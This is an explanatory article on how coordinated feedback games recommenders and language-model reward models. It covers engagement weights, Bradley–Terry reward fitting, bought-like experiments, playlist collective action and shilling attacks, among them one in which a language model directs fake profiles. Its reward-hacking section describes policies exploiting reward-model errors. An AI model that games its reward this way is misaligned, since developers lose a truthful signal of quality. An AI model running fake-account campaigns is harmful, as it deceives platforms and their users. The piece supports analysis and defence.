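# Gaming learned ranking and reward models through coordinated feedback

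## How feedback signals become scores

Many online services decide what to show or say using scores from a statistical model trained on people's reactions. A video site ranks clips by how likely each viewer is to watch them. A crowd-rating scheme publishes the notes that its raters find helpful, and chatbot developers train their models towards answers that people have tended to prefer. All of these systems learn from engagement signals, which are small recorded user actions such as a like, a view, a skip, a report or a thumbs-up. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that nearly half of the world's population uses recommender systems every day.

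Gaming such a score means moving it without a matching change in the quality it is meant to measure. Coordinated groups, meaning people or accounts that give feedback according to a shared plan, whatever their motive, often do this. De Toni and colleagues mention gig workers who acted together to change how an app treated them, and players who posted large numbers of negative reviews of games on the Steam store to protest against platform policies. Sometimes the group is really one actor who controls many Sybil accounts and presents them as separate people. A score can also go wrong without an attacker, when a developer's own training process pushes a model towards whatever the score overrates.

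### Choosing candidates, then scoring them

A large recommender cannot run its best model on every item for every visitor, so engineers split the work into stages. *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024) describes a fast model that narrows a catalogue of perhaps millions of products to a few hundred candidates, and a slower, more accurate model that ranks them. The user sees the top few. *E2E-GRec* (2025) notes that some systems add a re-ranking step to adjust the list for aims such as diversity, fairness or revenue.

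*On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (2021) treats the first stage as a set of nominators, each of which picks a candidate from its own pool, and the second as a ranker that can choose only among those candidates. An item that no nominator picks is never shown, even if the ranker would have scored it highly. Feedback can therefore help or hurt an item at either stage, which matters to anyone trying to change its position.

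The second stage is usually a learned ranker, a model that scores items to decide which ones users see first. Engineers fit it to a long record of past recommendations and what each user did, adjusting its parameters until its predictions match the record. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) writes the score for user u and item i as s(u, i) = f(φ_u, φ_i, ψ_ui), where the inputs describe the user, the item and the pair. A single network often predicts several outcomes, such as a click and the time a user will spend on the item. Other systems fit different models, such as the matrix factorisation used by Community Notes, X's scheme for crowd-written context on posts.

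### The weighted engagement score

Several predictions per item have to become one number before anything can go in order. The common solution is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reply) + w₃ · P(report) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this item, and each w is a weight that the platform's engineers choose, with negative weights for unwelcome actions.

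X, formerly Twitter, is a current example. As X describes it, the "For You" feed combines recent posts from accounts the viewer follows with posts from elsewhere, and one transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) predicts the viewer's reactions to all of them. On 13 August 2026 the company published the working weights. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for sharing a post by copying its link. It also lists −43.2 for clicking "not interested" and −234 for reporting a post.

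These weights change over time. A 2023 readme file, discussed by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, counted a like as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets. A like still counts as half a repost, but a reply now counts as only five reposts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* observed that platforms change their weights often and warned that people could use a public formula to game the ranking. X has held some things back for that reason, including the systems that predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

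Extra likes can move a post, as in this example with one viewer, two posts and three of the actions. The weights are X's, and the probabilities are invented. Post A scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.010 − 234 × 0.00005 = 0.0883, and post B scores slightly lower.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1.0% | 0.005% | 0.0883 |
| Post B | 6% | 1.2% | 0.005% | 0.0783 |
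| Post B after extra likes | 10% | 1.2% | 0.005% | 0.0983 |

Now suppose many members of a group like post B, and the ranker uses a post's recent like count as an input. In past data, posts with many early likes went on to get more, so the model raises its estimate of the chance that this viewer will like B from 6% to 10%. That adds 0.02 to B's score and moves it above A. The likes affect the score only through this prediction, so their effect depends on what the model has learned about similar posts and viewers. A plain "most liked" list would instead count every like in full.

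Many readers of X's code missed this distinction. The claim soon spread that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure obtained by dividing 234 by 0.5. Antipov reports that the developers added a correction the next day. They explained that the weights multiply probabilities, and that a report needs a large weight to have a noticeable effect because it is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. They also wrote that a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and that it counts for ranking only if the post reached the user through the home feed. Reports from a crowd that follows a link from a group chat should therefore have less effect. This account describes the system's design and does not measure what happens to real posts. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code written with AI help, reasonably cautions that coordinated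 reports could still influence the model's training, or moderation systems outside the formula.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

Chatbot developers face a different shortage, the lack of a predefined reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a sequence of decisions. The state is the text so far, and each action chooses the next token (a word or part of one), which is then added to the text. Unlike a win in Go, the helpfulness of a summary isn't determined by rules, so developers have to learn the reward from human data.

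They do it with a reward model, a model fitted to human preferences that scores a language model's outputs during training. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the standard method, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain, developers fit the reward model to these choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise choices into scores:

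P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_a − s_b)))

Here s_a and s_b are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 3 has meaning only when compared with another score.

Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose 100 people compare two answers, a and b, and 60 prefer a. The best-fitting score lead for a is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The formula does not distinguish considered judgements from votes cast to manipulate the result, so if one person then adds 20 votes for b through Sybil accounts, the tally becomes 60 to 60 and the fitted lead falls to zero.

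A reward model uses a neural network to compute the score s from the text of the prompt and the answer, so it can score answers that nobody has rated. Training on one pair also changes the scores of other answers with similar features. As a result, a batch of deliberately chosen votes can affect the scores of many answers the voters never saw.

### Training a policy, with a penalty for drifting

The language model in training is called the policy. The training algorithm samples answers from it, obtains their scores from the reward model, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unchecked, this could carry the policy a long way from the fluent model it started as, so developers subtract a penalty. Wang and colleagues give the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is to maximise

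E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer sampled from the policy π, r the reward model's score, and E the average over prompts and answers. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model π_ref, normally the policy's own starting point. To compute it, one takes answers from the current policy and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. The coefficient β sets the price of moving.

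If a prompt has only two possible answers, which the starting model gives equally often, and a reward model scores them 1 and 0, the best policy without a penalty always gives the first answer. With a penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. It then gives the first answer 73% of the time for β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time for β = 0.1. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, but the scores still determine which answer it moves towards. Because the calculation doesn't include the quality of the answers, the policy moves just as far towards the first answer if the reward model has scored it too high by mistake.

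### Why feedback is only a proxy

A proxy is a measurable score that a system optimises in place of the quality its designers want. For example, a platform can record that someone liked a post, but not whether the post was accurate or whether the reader will be glad tomorrow to have spent time on it. Similarly, a rater's choice between two answers shows only which one looked better to that rater at that moment.

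Wang and colleagues write r* for what developers want, which nobody observes directly, and r̃ for the proxy reward, and call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. This difference is hard to interpret because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. Their definition of a misspecified reward, one that fails to order outputs as r* would, is more useful in practice. For instance, raters may favour an authoritative tone because it often accompanies a good answer. A reward model that has learned this preference will score a confident wrong answer above a hesitant right one.

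Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proxy can work well when nobody is optimising for it. For example, most authoritative answers may be better than most rambling ones. Optimising for the proxy favours outputs whose scores overstate their quality. Over-optimisation is the extreme case, in which the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls, often after both have initially improved.

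Coordinated feedback makes likes a less reliable proxy, because a like carries information about a post only if the person who gave it was reacting to the post. When people give likes by agreement or for payment, the count measures the size of the campaign instead.

### Three routes to a wrong score

**Inflating a count that the system reads directly** takes the least knowledge. The actors may be buyers of likes, organised fans or the operator of a set of Sybil accounts. They control a number attached to an item. They need to know which number matters and whether it should go up or down, but not how the ranker works. The ranker's parameters don't change. Post B rose in this way.

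**Changing the training data.** Feedback poisoning means supplying chosen feedback so that a model trained on it behaves as the supplier wants. The suppliers can be ordinary users, paid raters, or an attacker who injects fake profiles, which the recommender literature calls a shilling attack. They need no access to the model, but they must control a share of the training records, know that the system will learn from those records, and know roughly which feedback goes with the behaviour they want. Coordination can be loose. In the set-up that De Toni and colleagues study, members share a target and an action but never have to synchronise in real time. The feedback takes effect when the operator next fits some part of the system to the data, which may not be the whole ranker. De Toni and colleagues keep their ranker fixed and recompute only a filtering threshold from users' feedback.

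**Searching for outputs that a fixed model overrates.** This method requires no false feedback. In language-model training, the training algorithm does the searching by adjusting the policy, using only a score for each output. It isn't designed to exploit the reward model's errors and has no information about where they are, but it finds them because it reinforces whatever scores well. According to Wang and colleagues, strong optimisation pushes the policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score. A person can do the same search more slowly by trying many headlines and keeping the ones that rank well.

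One system can combine these routes. A bought like immediately raises the like count and may later be used as training data. Poisoned votes can leave a reward model with an error that the training algorithm then exploits and amplifies.

### Two defences

An input diversity limit either caps the influence of similar or related sources or requires support from dissimilar ones. With a cap, a hundred accounts that always like the same posts might count for little more than one. With a support requirement, an item might need approval from people who usually disagree with each other before it rises. Limiting feedback sources is different from varying the contents of the feed. X's ranker does the latter by scaling down the score of each further post by the same author, to no less than a quarter of its original value, but this places no limit on who supplies the likes.

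Delayed signal weighting means counting a signal only after a wait, or giving later outcomes more weight than immediate reactions. A platform might hold new likes for a few days and drop those from accounts it finds to be fake in the meantime. A chatbot developer might give more weight to evidence a week later that the advice worked than to an immediate thumbs-up.

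## Bought likes and views on live platforms

Online sellers offer likes, views, comments and followers in bulk and deliver them through accounts they control. *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (2022) traces this market to ranking algorithms that use popularity as a stand-in for quality and show popular posts to more people, so some people will pay to look popular. Researchers have measured how cheap fake engagement is and how long it lasts, but they know much less about whether it changes what other people see.

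### The 2025 purchase experiment

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, has repeatedly bought fake engagement since 2019 to test whether platforms catch it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025 on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, X, Bluesky and the Russian network VKontakte. The team registered 28 fake accounts, published 126 non-political posts from them and ordered engagement from ten sellers. It checked how much of the engagement remained after four weeks and how many of the accounts that had delivered it still existed after five weeks.

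The reported total is over 100,000 units of engagement (single likes, views, shares or comments), delivered by more than 30,000 accounts. The itemised figures of 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares add up to slightly less, at 99,045. The team also bought followers, which this list omits and which may account for the difference.

The price is less certain. The main text gives €252 for these purchases, and PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* repeats that figure. However, the executive summary gives €252 as the cost of a separate test with paid adverts, and the itemised costs of that test, €130 and €121, add up to €251. A chapter on cryptocurrency payments puts the ten payments to sellers at about $230 in total. The 100,000 units may not have cost exactly €252, but both totals come to about a quarter of a cent per unit.

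Prices also vary by type of engagement. Ten euros would have bought 156,000 views on X, while comments cost far more per unit because they take more work. Sellers appear to have regular customers. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit, which wrote the payments chapter, found that one seller, probably based in Russia, received about $265,000 at a single address in roughly 26 months. This suggests buyers think the service is worth paying for, though they could be wrong.

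The table shows the removal results from 2025 and from the previous round, which Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk ran in August and September 2024 (*Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2024).

| Platform | Accounts removed after five weeks, 2025 | Engagement left after four weeks, 2025 | Engagement left after four weeks, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70.4% | 99.3% |
| X | 82% | 43.4% | 61.9% |
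| YouTube | 55% | 56.2% | 78.7% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | not tested |
| Facebook | 39% | 79.4% | 93.5% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84.0% | 98.6% |
| TikTok | 4% | 83.1% or 68.1% | 99.9% |

TikTok has two values for 2025 because the centre's text and table give different figures. The text groups TikTok with Instagram among the weaker performers, which fits the higher figure better. Most platforms left the majority of the fake engagement in place, but four of the seven removed more than half of the fake accounts. PPC Land incorrectly wrote that most platforms left the majority of both in place.

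Deleting an account often left its likes behind. VKontakte removed nearly all the accounts involved, but about 70% of the engagement remained, and on Bluesky none of it disappeared. If a ranker uses the like count, deleting the account doesn't correct the ranking unless the platform also removes the likes. On average, about three quarters of each order arrived within 72 hours, so a purge in the fourth week would come too late for a ranker that relies on recent activity. The speed of delivery also affects how long a platform would have to wait before trusting a like.

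User reports did little to help. Five weeks after the purchases, the team reported a sample of the fake accounts, and within five days no platform had removed more than a quarter of the accounts reported to it. X, which had removed 82% of the accounts on its own, removed only 2.5% of those reported. TikTok cleared the fake activity from posts that the team sent to it directly, but similar activity stayed on the others.

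Platforms seem to have improved, though the rounds differ in size and method. In the first round, from May to August 2019, Bay and Fredheim (*Falling Behind*, 2019) bought about 54,000 units for €300 and found four in five still online after four weeks. In 2024, €58 bought about 24,000 units on six platforms, and 86% remained. The average share of accounts removed rose from 15% in 2024 (restated as 13% in the 2025 edition) to 50% in 2025. Much of that rise comes from VKontakte, where the share went from 2% to 96%.

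All these rounds measure supply, price and removal. The team watched the counters on its own posts and did not record how often those posts appeared in other people's feeds. A platform might leave a fake like on display but ignore it when ranking, and a like that disappears in the third week may already have raised the post's ranking in the first. The removal rate therefore does not show how much the purchase changed the ranking.

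The advert test doesn't fill this gap. Its 206,234 views came from advertising campaigns that the team ran through purchased accounts, so the platforms showed the posts because they were paid to.

### Who saw the deceptive networks on Facebook and Instagram

Only the platforms hold full records of who saw what. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) uses such records, obtained through a collaboration between Meta and outside researchers. It covers 49 networks that Meta removed for misleading people about who was behind them. Meta had classed 13 as coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate, while the other 36 sought money and used political posts largely to attract clicks. The researchers counted the adult US users who saw the networks' content between 26 June 2020 and 15 February 2021. A Facebook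 post counted as seen if it was on screen for more than a quarter of a second.

The networks reached 36.8 million Facebook users, or 14.6% of those active in the period, and 3.0 million Instagram users, or 1.9%, not counting people reached only by adverts. These are probably minimum figures, since Meta may have missed some networks and had not kept all the data on others. Most people saw little of this content. Among study participants who saw any of it in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of 0.3% of their views of political content on Facebook.

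A few networks accounted for most of the reach. Three networks reached nearly 80% of the exposed Facebook users, and one network reached 95% of those on Instagram. Eight Facebook networks reached fewer than 1,000 people each. Viewing was also uneven, with 1% of active users accounting for 55% of all views of this content on Facebook and 96% on Instagram.

The most successful network on Facebook belonged to Rally Forge, a US marketing firm. Its own accounts reached 1.3 million people, but reshares by accounts outside the network reached 13 million. Across all the networks, under 6% of the Facebook users who saw the content shared it. Most of the networks stayed small, and those that grew did so mainly because real people shared their posts, so running fake accounts was evidently not enough to reach a large audience.

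Unlike the purchase experiments, this study measures exposure, but it cannot show how much of that exposure came from fake likes. The networks wrote their own posts, and some had other ways of reaching people. Rally Forge ran 513 adverts during the study period, and a group in Kosovo had taken over an existing comedy page. Appel and colleagues also looked for an effect of the ranking algorithm, using an experiment that had given some users a chronological feed and others a feed without reshares. Those users saw less of the networks' content, but they also used Facebook less overall. Too few participants had seen any of the content for the researchers to separate the effect of the changed feeds from the effect of using Facebook less.

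### How early popularity can feed on itself

Ordinary users can extend a campaign by resharing, but also by choosing whatever already looks popular. *Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) simulated this second process in a star-rating system with 50 items of differing quality. Each item starts with 0, 2, 5 or 10 honest reviews, and then a single attacker gives the worst item the top rating and the best item the lowest. After that, honest users arrive one at a time and each picks an item to rate.

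Users in the model favour items with high displayed average ratings. The rule for their choices, in its usual form, makes the chance of picking an item proportional to exp(β · r), where r is the item's displayed average and β sets how closely people follow the ratings. With β = 1.5, the lowest value in the main simulations, a user is about 4.5 times as likely to pick an item showing four stars as one showing three. With β = 4, the highest value, the ratio is about 55.

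Suppose an item deserves two stars. If it has no reviews, one false five-star rating makes its displayed average 5.0. If it already has ten honest reviews averaging two stars, the same rating lifts the average only to 2.3. In the first case, the item draws attention away from better items, which then collect fewer ratings. In the simulation, the attack did the most damage when items had no earlier reviews, did much less when they had two, and added almost no error to the final ratings when they had five or ten.

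Later users can also reduce the effect. Fujisaki and Yang made some of them contrarians, who prefer to look at items with low averages. Making 10% of users contrarians gave most of the benefit. Contrarians were better at stopping the worst item from rising than at restoring the best one after the attack had pushed it down.

Fujisaki and Yang simulated one attacker in a simplified market and assumed the share of contrarians rather than measuring it. Likes also work differently from star ratings. A disappointed user can lower an average rating, but someone who scrolls past a post leaves its like count unchanged, so a ranker that only counts likes lacks this correction. A learned ranker that also records skips could have it, because each real viewer who ignores the post is evidence against the prediction raised by the bought likes.

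Both kinds of ranker are most vulnerable early on, when they have little honest feedback to outweigh false signals. Fujisaki and Yang suggest that platforms delay using popularity as a signal, or give it less weight, until enough honest reviews have arrived.

### Evidence from live rankings

A limited search found no field experiment in which researchers bought engagement and then tracked how a learned recommender changed what it showed to other users. The closest studies concern the discussion site Reddit and rankings based on votes. Collins's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, a magazine article about one such experiment, reports that a single random upvote raised a post's later score. Nobody had bought the vote, so the result shows how other users respond to a small early lead, whatever its source.

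Another team used its own fake accounts and, according to Vice's *Researchers Apologize for Gaming Reddit with Fake Accounts*, easily got posts onto the front page of a network security forum. The team had less success on the much busier world news forum, though it pushed one post's score down from 70 to 30. This difference fits the simulation, in which false ratings matter less as honest ones accumulate. But both forums count votes directly, so neither result shows how a learned ranker would respond.

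*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment with a video platform, provides the best evidence on how a learned recommender responds to a small intervention, though it involved no bought signals. The campaign it studied changed the ranking of at most one in 400 of the videos recommended to treated users. During the campaign week, those users' total usage rose by about 2% and their night-time usage by nearly 15%, and some of the effect on engagement lasted for several weeks. The researchers attribute this to the recommender adapting to the change. If bought likes got a post into people's feeds, similar adaptation might prolong their effect. But the campaign changed the ranking directly, while bought likes first have to get past the platform's filters, and the ranker may still not give them weight.

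## Listeners who reorder playlists to promote a song

Streaming services train their recommenders on listeners' playlists, so a group of fans can change the training data without buying anything or opening a fake account. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tested how much this could promote one song. Each member of a simulated fan group added the song to an existing playlist, following an agreed rule about where to put it. The researchers then trained a recommender on the altered data and counted how often it suggested the song to other listeners. The purchase experiments did not measure this outcome, but this study used the researchers' own copy of a recommender, not a live service.

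The idea comes from a theory of algorithmic collective action that Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2023. In this theory, people who supply a platform's training data coordinate changes to their own part of it so that the resulting model does something they want. Hardt and colleagues showed that a group could teach a model to associate an agreed signal with a label the group chose. Fans who reorder their playlists to promote a song have less control, because they want to change recommendations for other people's playlists, which they can't edit.

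### How the recommender learns from order

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used a public version of a transformer that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users. Given the first few songs of a playlist, the model suggests what should follow. It represents each song as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on which songs share playlists. An attention function then combines the vectors of the songs so far into one vector for the playlist, taking their order into account. The score of a candidate song s for a playlist p is the inner product of the two vectors:

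score(s, p) = ⟨h_s, h_p⟩

The model recommends the songs with the highest scores.

The training algorithm fits the attention function by going through each playlist one position at a time. At each position, the songs up to that point are the context and the later songs are the correct answers. The algorithm adjusts the function until correct answers tend to score higher than songs sampled from elsewhere. A fan who inserts a new song makes it a correct answer for the contexts before it. The song's own vector depends only on which playlists contain it, so its position affects only the attention function.

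Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used a dataset, published by Spotify, of a million playlists that US users made between 2010 and 2017, with an average of about 66 songs each. They treated each playlist as a separate user, set aside 20,000 for validation and testing, and trained the model on the rest. The fans were a random sample of 10 to 20,000 playlists, or 0.001% to 2% of the data, and the song they promoted was new to the dataset. After training, the researchers gave the model the first one to ten songs of each test playlist and checked whether it recommended the new song. They repeated the procedure five times with different random splits.

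### Where the fans put the song

A recommender shows a limited number of songs, so a song that ranks just below the cut-off gets no exposure. Fans who place their song at random positions may raise its score slightly in many contexts without reaching the cut-off in any of them. They do better to focus on contexts where the song can reach the cut-off, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tried two ways of choosing these.

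Suppose only four playlists in the dataset contain some obscure song, and one of them belongs to a fan. If the fan puts the new song directly after it, the new song makes up a quarter of the songs that follow the obscure one. A simple recommender that counted which song comes next would then rank the new song highly after the obscure one. The real model generalises from similar contexts instead of counting, but the new song still benefits from having few competitors.

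The group finds the song that appears most often in its members' playlists and inserts the new song just before it. The model has learned which listening contexts lead to the common song, and the new song now follows those same contexts. Competition is stronger in those contexts, so this method needs a larger group.

For either method, the fans only need to know that the model learns from the order of songs. They don't need access to its parameters or details of its architecture. The rare-song method also needs outside data, because many songs appear only once in the group's own playlists and the group can't tell which are rare overall. With a 1% sample of the training data, the group achieved about 30% of the effect it would have had with full information, and with a 10% sample, more than half.

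A further test separated the effect of the song's position from the effect of adding it. The researchers inserted the song into the same playlists, either before one of three common songs or at random. It usually scored among the top 50 songs for the targeted contexts when placed before one of the common songs, but generally not when placed at random. Both versions contained the song equally often, so the difference came from its position.

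### What 25-fold amplification means

Amplification compares a song's share of the recommendations with its share of the training data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner define it as

Amp(α) = (S(α) − S(0)) / α

where α is the fraction of training playlists that the group altered, and S is the fraction of test playlists for which the model recommends the song. S(0) is zero for a new song. An amplification of 1 means that the song appears in recommendations as often as in the training data.

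Suppose that fans alter 0.025% of the playlists, or about 250. With an amplification of 1, the song would reach 0.025% of test playlists, or two or three out of 10,000. With an amplification of 25, it would reach 0.625%, or about 62.

| Playlists altered | Placement | Amplification | Test playlists reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 250 (0.025%) | After rare songs | Up to 25 | 0.6% |
| About 1,000 (0.1%) | After rare songs | 16 on average | 1.6% |
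| About 20,000 (2%) | Before common songs | About 10 | 20% |

The last column is the group's share multiplied by the amplification. The smallest group has the most influence per member, but the largest reaches far more listeners.

According to the paper's introduction, groups with as few as 60 playlists, about 0.006% of the training data, achieved the 25-fold result. The abstract similarly gives a share of less than 0.01%. The results section instead reports it for 0.025% of the training data, which is four times as many playlists. The higher figure is safer to rely on because it comes with the detailed results.

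The paper also reports that the promoted song has a 40-fold advantage over an average song that is equally rare, occurring naturally in 0.025% of playlists. This figure is higher than the 25-fold gain, which is relative to the promoted song's own share of the data, because the recommender rarely recommends such ordinary songs. Together, the two figures imply that their amplification is only about 0.6. The paper's closing discussion mistakenly uses 25 for the comparison with an average song.

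Results varied a lot between runs. For groups of 0.1%, amplification averaged 16, with a standard deviation of 7. According to the main text, random placement had no success at this size, but an appendix lists an average of 3.4, with a standard deviation of 4.5. Careful placement still did much better. It also kept working when the researchers changed the model's training settings, with averages between 16 and 28, but it had almost no effect when they stopped training after a single pass through the data.

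### Who pays for the promotion

The recommender remained about as accurate as before. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured accuracy with NDCG, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when a model ranks relevant songs near the top. The unaltered model scored about 0.35, and even a large group lowered this by less than 0.0008. They calculated that the loss would have been about 15 times larger if the promoted song had displaced the first relevant recommendation each time.

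Members of the group also kept most of their own recommendations. About 80% of the top 50 songs stayed the same for the contexts they had targeted, almost regardless of where they had put the song. The researchers think the remaining changes mostly reflect the model's ordinary instability between training runs.

Other artists must lose some recommendations, because the total number is fixed. The researchers grouped songs by popularity and found no group that lost disproportionately. This rules out a heavy loss for obscure songs in general, for example, but it is weaker evidence about individual artists. The promoted song can take at most one place in each of 10,000 test playlists, and more than two million other songs share the loss. The average loss per song would round to zero even if a few artists bore most of it.

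A small promotion could still matter to a new artist. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner calculate that 10,000 streams earn about $40 in royalties, and that a 25-fold increase would raise this to $1,000. That assumes streams rise in proportion to recommendations, and the experiment had no listeners who could play or skip the song.

### When the profiles are fake

The hostile version of this technique is the shilling attack, or profile injection, in which one actor gives fake (Sybil) accounts invented histories. It exploits collaborative filtering, which recommends to each person what similar people liked. A fake account imitates the tastes of real users and also favours the item its owner wants to promote. The recommender treats the account as similar to those users and recommends the item to them. Lam and Riedl's *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004) is the usual starting point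 for this research, but Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, credit an earlier paper with the idea and Lam and Riedl with the first systematic study of its effects.

Later attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to at least 1% of the user base, or 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. Mao and colleagues claim to have cut this to 0.05%, or 500 accounts. Their method uses a second item that the intended audience is already inclined to like. The fake accounts interact with both items, so the recommender learns to associate them, and some of the second item's appeal carries over to the promoted one. This resembles the fans' use of a common song, except that the fake accounts' histories are invented.

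In the main example, which used Amazon book data, five fake accounts got the target book into the top 20 recommendations for 0.38% of a group of like-minded users. An older attack with the same number of accounts reached nobody. The percentages for this group are all multiples of 0.0952%, which suggests that the group had about 1,050 people and that the five accounts reached four of them.

Chance matters a great deal with numbers this small. In a repeated test on randomly chosen users, the new method reached 0.19% and the older one 0.15%, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of the new method's results. On a film dataset with about 6,000 users, where 0.05% meant a single fake account, the attack raised the target's exposure from 5.8% to 6.2% for one recommender. But the paper lists two values for that recommender without an attack, 5.4% and 5.8%, which differ by more than the attack's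 apparent effect. The results at 0.1% are more convincing, with ten fake accounts getting the book to 1.14% of the like-minded group, or about 12 people.

In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) used one language model to direct a whole group of fake profiles over several rounds. The model uses the recommendations shown to its own accounts to judge whether the campaign is working. Most earlier attacks fixed the fake profiles in advance or designed each one separately.

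On a small film dataset, the method put an unpopular film into the top 10 for 4.0% of test users, compared with 1.4% for the best earlier attack and 0.18% with no attack. On Amazon data, the figures were 1.6%, 0.6% and 0.04%. In a separate comparison, stronger language models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 4.2% and the much smaller Gemma 2 2B reaching 2.2%. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of fake accounts from 0.5% to 3% of users, at least ten times IndirectAD's smallest share. Their results therefore support the claim that a handful of accounts is enough less strongly than the claim that coordination makes each account more effective.

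### What offline tests leave out

All these experiments train a recommender on a fixed public dataset and then inspect its output. A live platform would also try to block fake accounts. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out the cost of creating accounts and several kinds of fraud detection, and they warn against treating their results as direct evidence about large commercial systems.

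An attacker also has to guess which model the platform uses, and a wrong guess can weaken the attack. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an existing attack that tunes fake profiles against one recommender. The profiles increased the target items' exposure by 32% on that recommender, but by only 16% to 22% on three others. The paper proposes a way to narrow this gap, which may shrink as attacks improve. The playlist experiment partly avoids the problem because the fans never tune anything against a model, but it tests only one recommender design.

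The study also doesn't include real listeners' reactions to the song. Skips could counteract the promotion, as they could with bought likes. If listeners instead add the song to their own playlists, the next round of training could strengthen the promotion. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner mention the second possibility, but they trained the model only once after the fans' changes, so they could not observe either effect. They also chose the fans' playlists at random from all playlists. Real fans of one artist probably have similar tastes, so their playlists would contain fewer kinds of context.

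### Is coordination by real fans abuse?

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner argue that such a campaign need not be harmful. The fans in their study are real users who insert one song and leave the rest of their playlists alone. Even the unaltered model gave 80% of its recommendations to a tenth of the artists. Streaming services already sell promotion to artists, which the researchers compare to payola, the practice of paying radio stations to play a record. A fan campaign offers artists who can't afford such promotion a way to be heard. It might even help the service, because a new song has no listening history and the fans' choices are evidence that somebody likes it.

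A fan may sincerely like the song, but the group chooses its position in the playlist because the competition there is weak or the context is common. Neither reason is evidence of taste or shows that other listeners in that context would enjoy the song. The model also cannot distinguish sincere fans from Sybil accounts if both supply the same playlists.

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) gives the most precise account of when such coordination helps. It models a recommender as a table of users and items from which the platform learns only the strongest patterns. Recommendations are poor when a majority likes popular items, a minority has sufficiently different tastes, and the platform explores too little to learn what the minority wants. If everyone then gives honest feedback, the minority receives popular items it doesn't care for. Members of the majority can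 correct this by deliberately interacting with a niche item.

Suppose 100 readers rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, while 10 others do the reverse. Each group's ratings form a pattern, and the pattern's strength, called its singular value, is here the square root of the group's size, or 10 for the majority and about 3.2 for the minority. If the platform only learns patterns stronger than 4, it learns nothing about what the 10 readers like. If 20 of the majority readers instead rate the niche book 0.9, the second pattern's strength rises to about 4.7, so the platform learns it and recommends the niche book to the 10 readers who like it. The 20 readers who changed their ratings still get the popular book, because they rate it higher.

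A boost of 0.5 would bring the strength to only 3.7, and nothing would change. With a boost of 1.2, the platform would learn the pattern but would also recommend the niche book to the volunteers, who don't want it. In a range between these two values, some users gain and nobody loses. Fedorova and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds a suitable boost where one exists, which requires the group to share information about its members' preferences.

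The platform can also benefit, most clearly if it values accurate recommendations. Fedorova and colleagues also find a gain for a platform that values total engagement, but their measure includes the volunteers' extra interactions, so it would rise somewhat even if nobody received better recommendations.

They tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and rate books. They fine-tuned a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then repeated the training after simulated readers had added niche books to their shelves. Recommendations improved significantly for the readers who preferred those books, with very little effect on overall accuracy. But the group adding the books contained 80% of the users whose main interest was the 30 most popular books. The result supports the claim that a mass movement can help an underserved audience, but provides little evidence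 about whether 60 or 250 people could.

Fedorova and colleagues cite campaigns on TikTok to support books by marginalised authors. In their survey of 100 platform users, 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others saw. The survey didn't establish how many of them acted as part of a group. Some may have avoided content in order to suppress it, which groups can also try to do through coordinated negative feedback.

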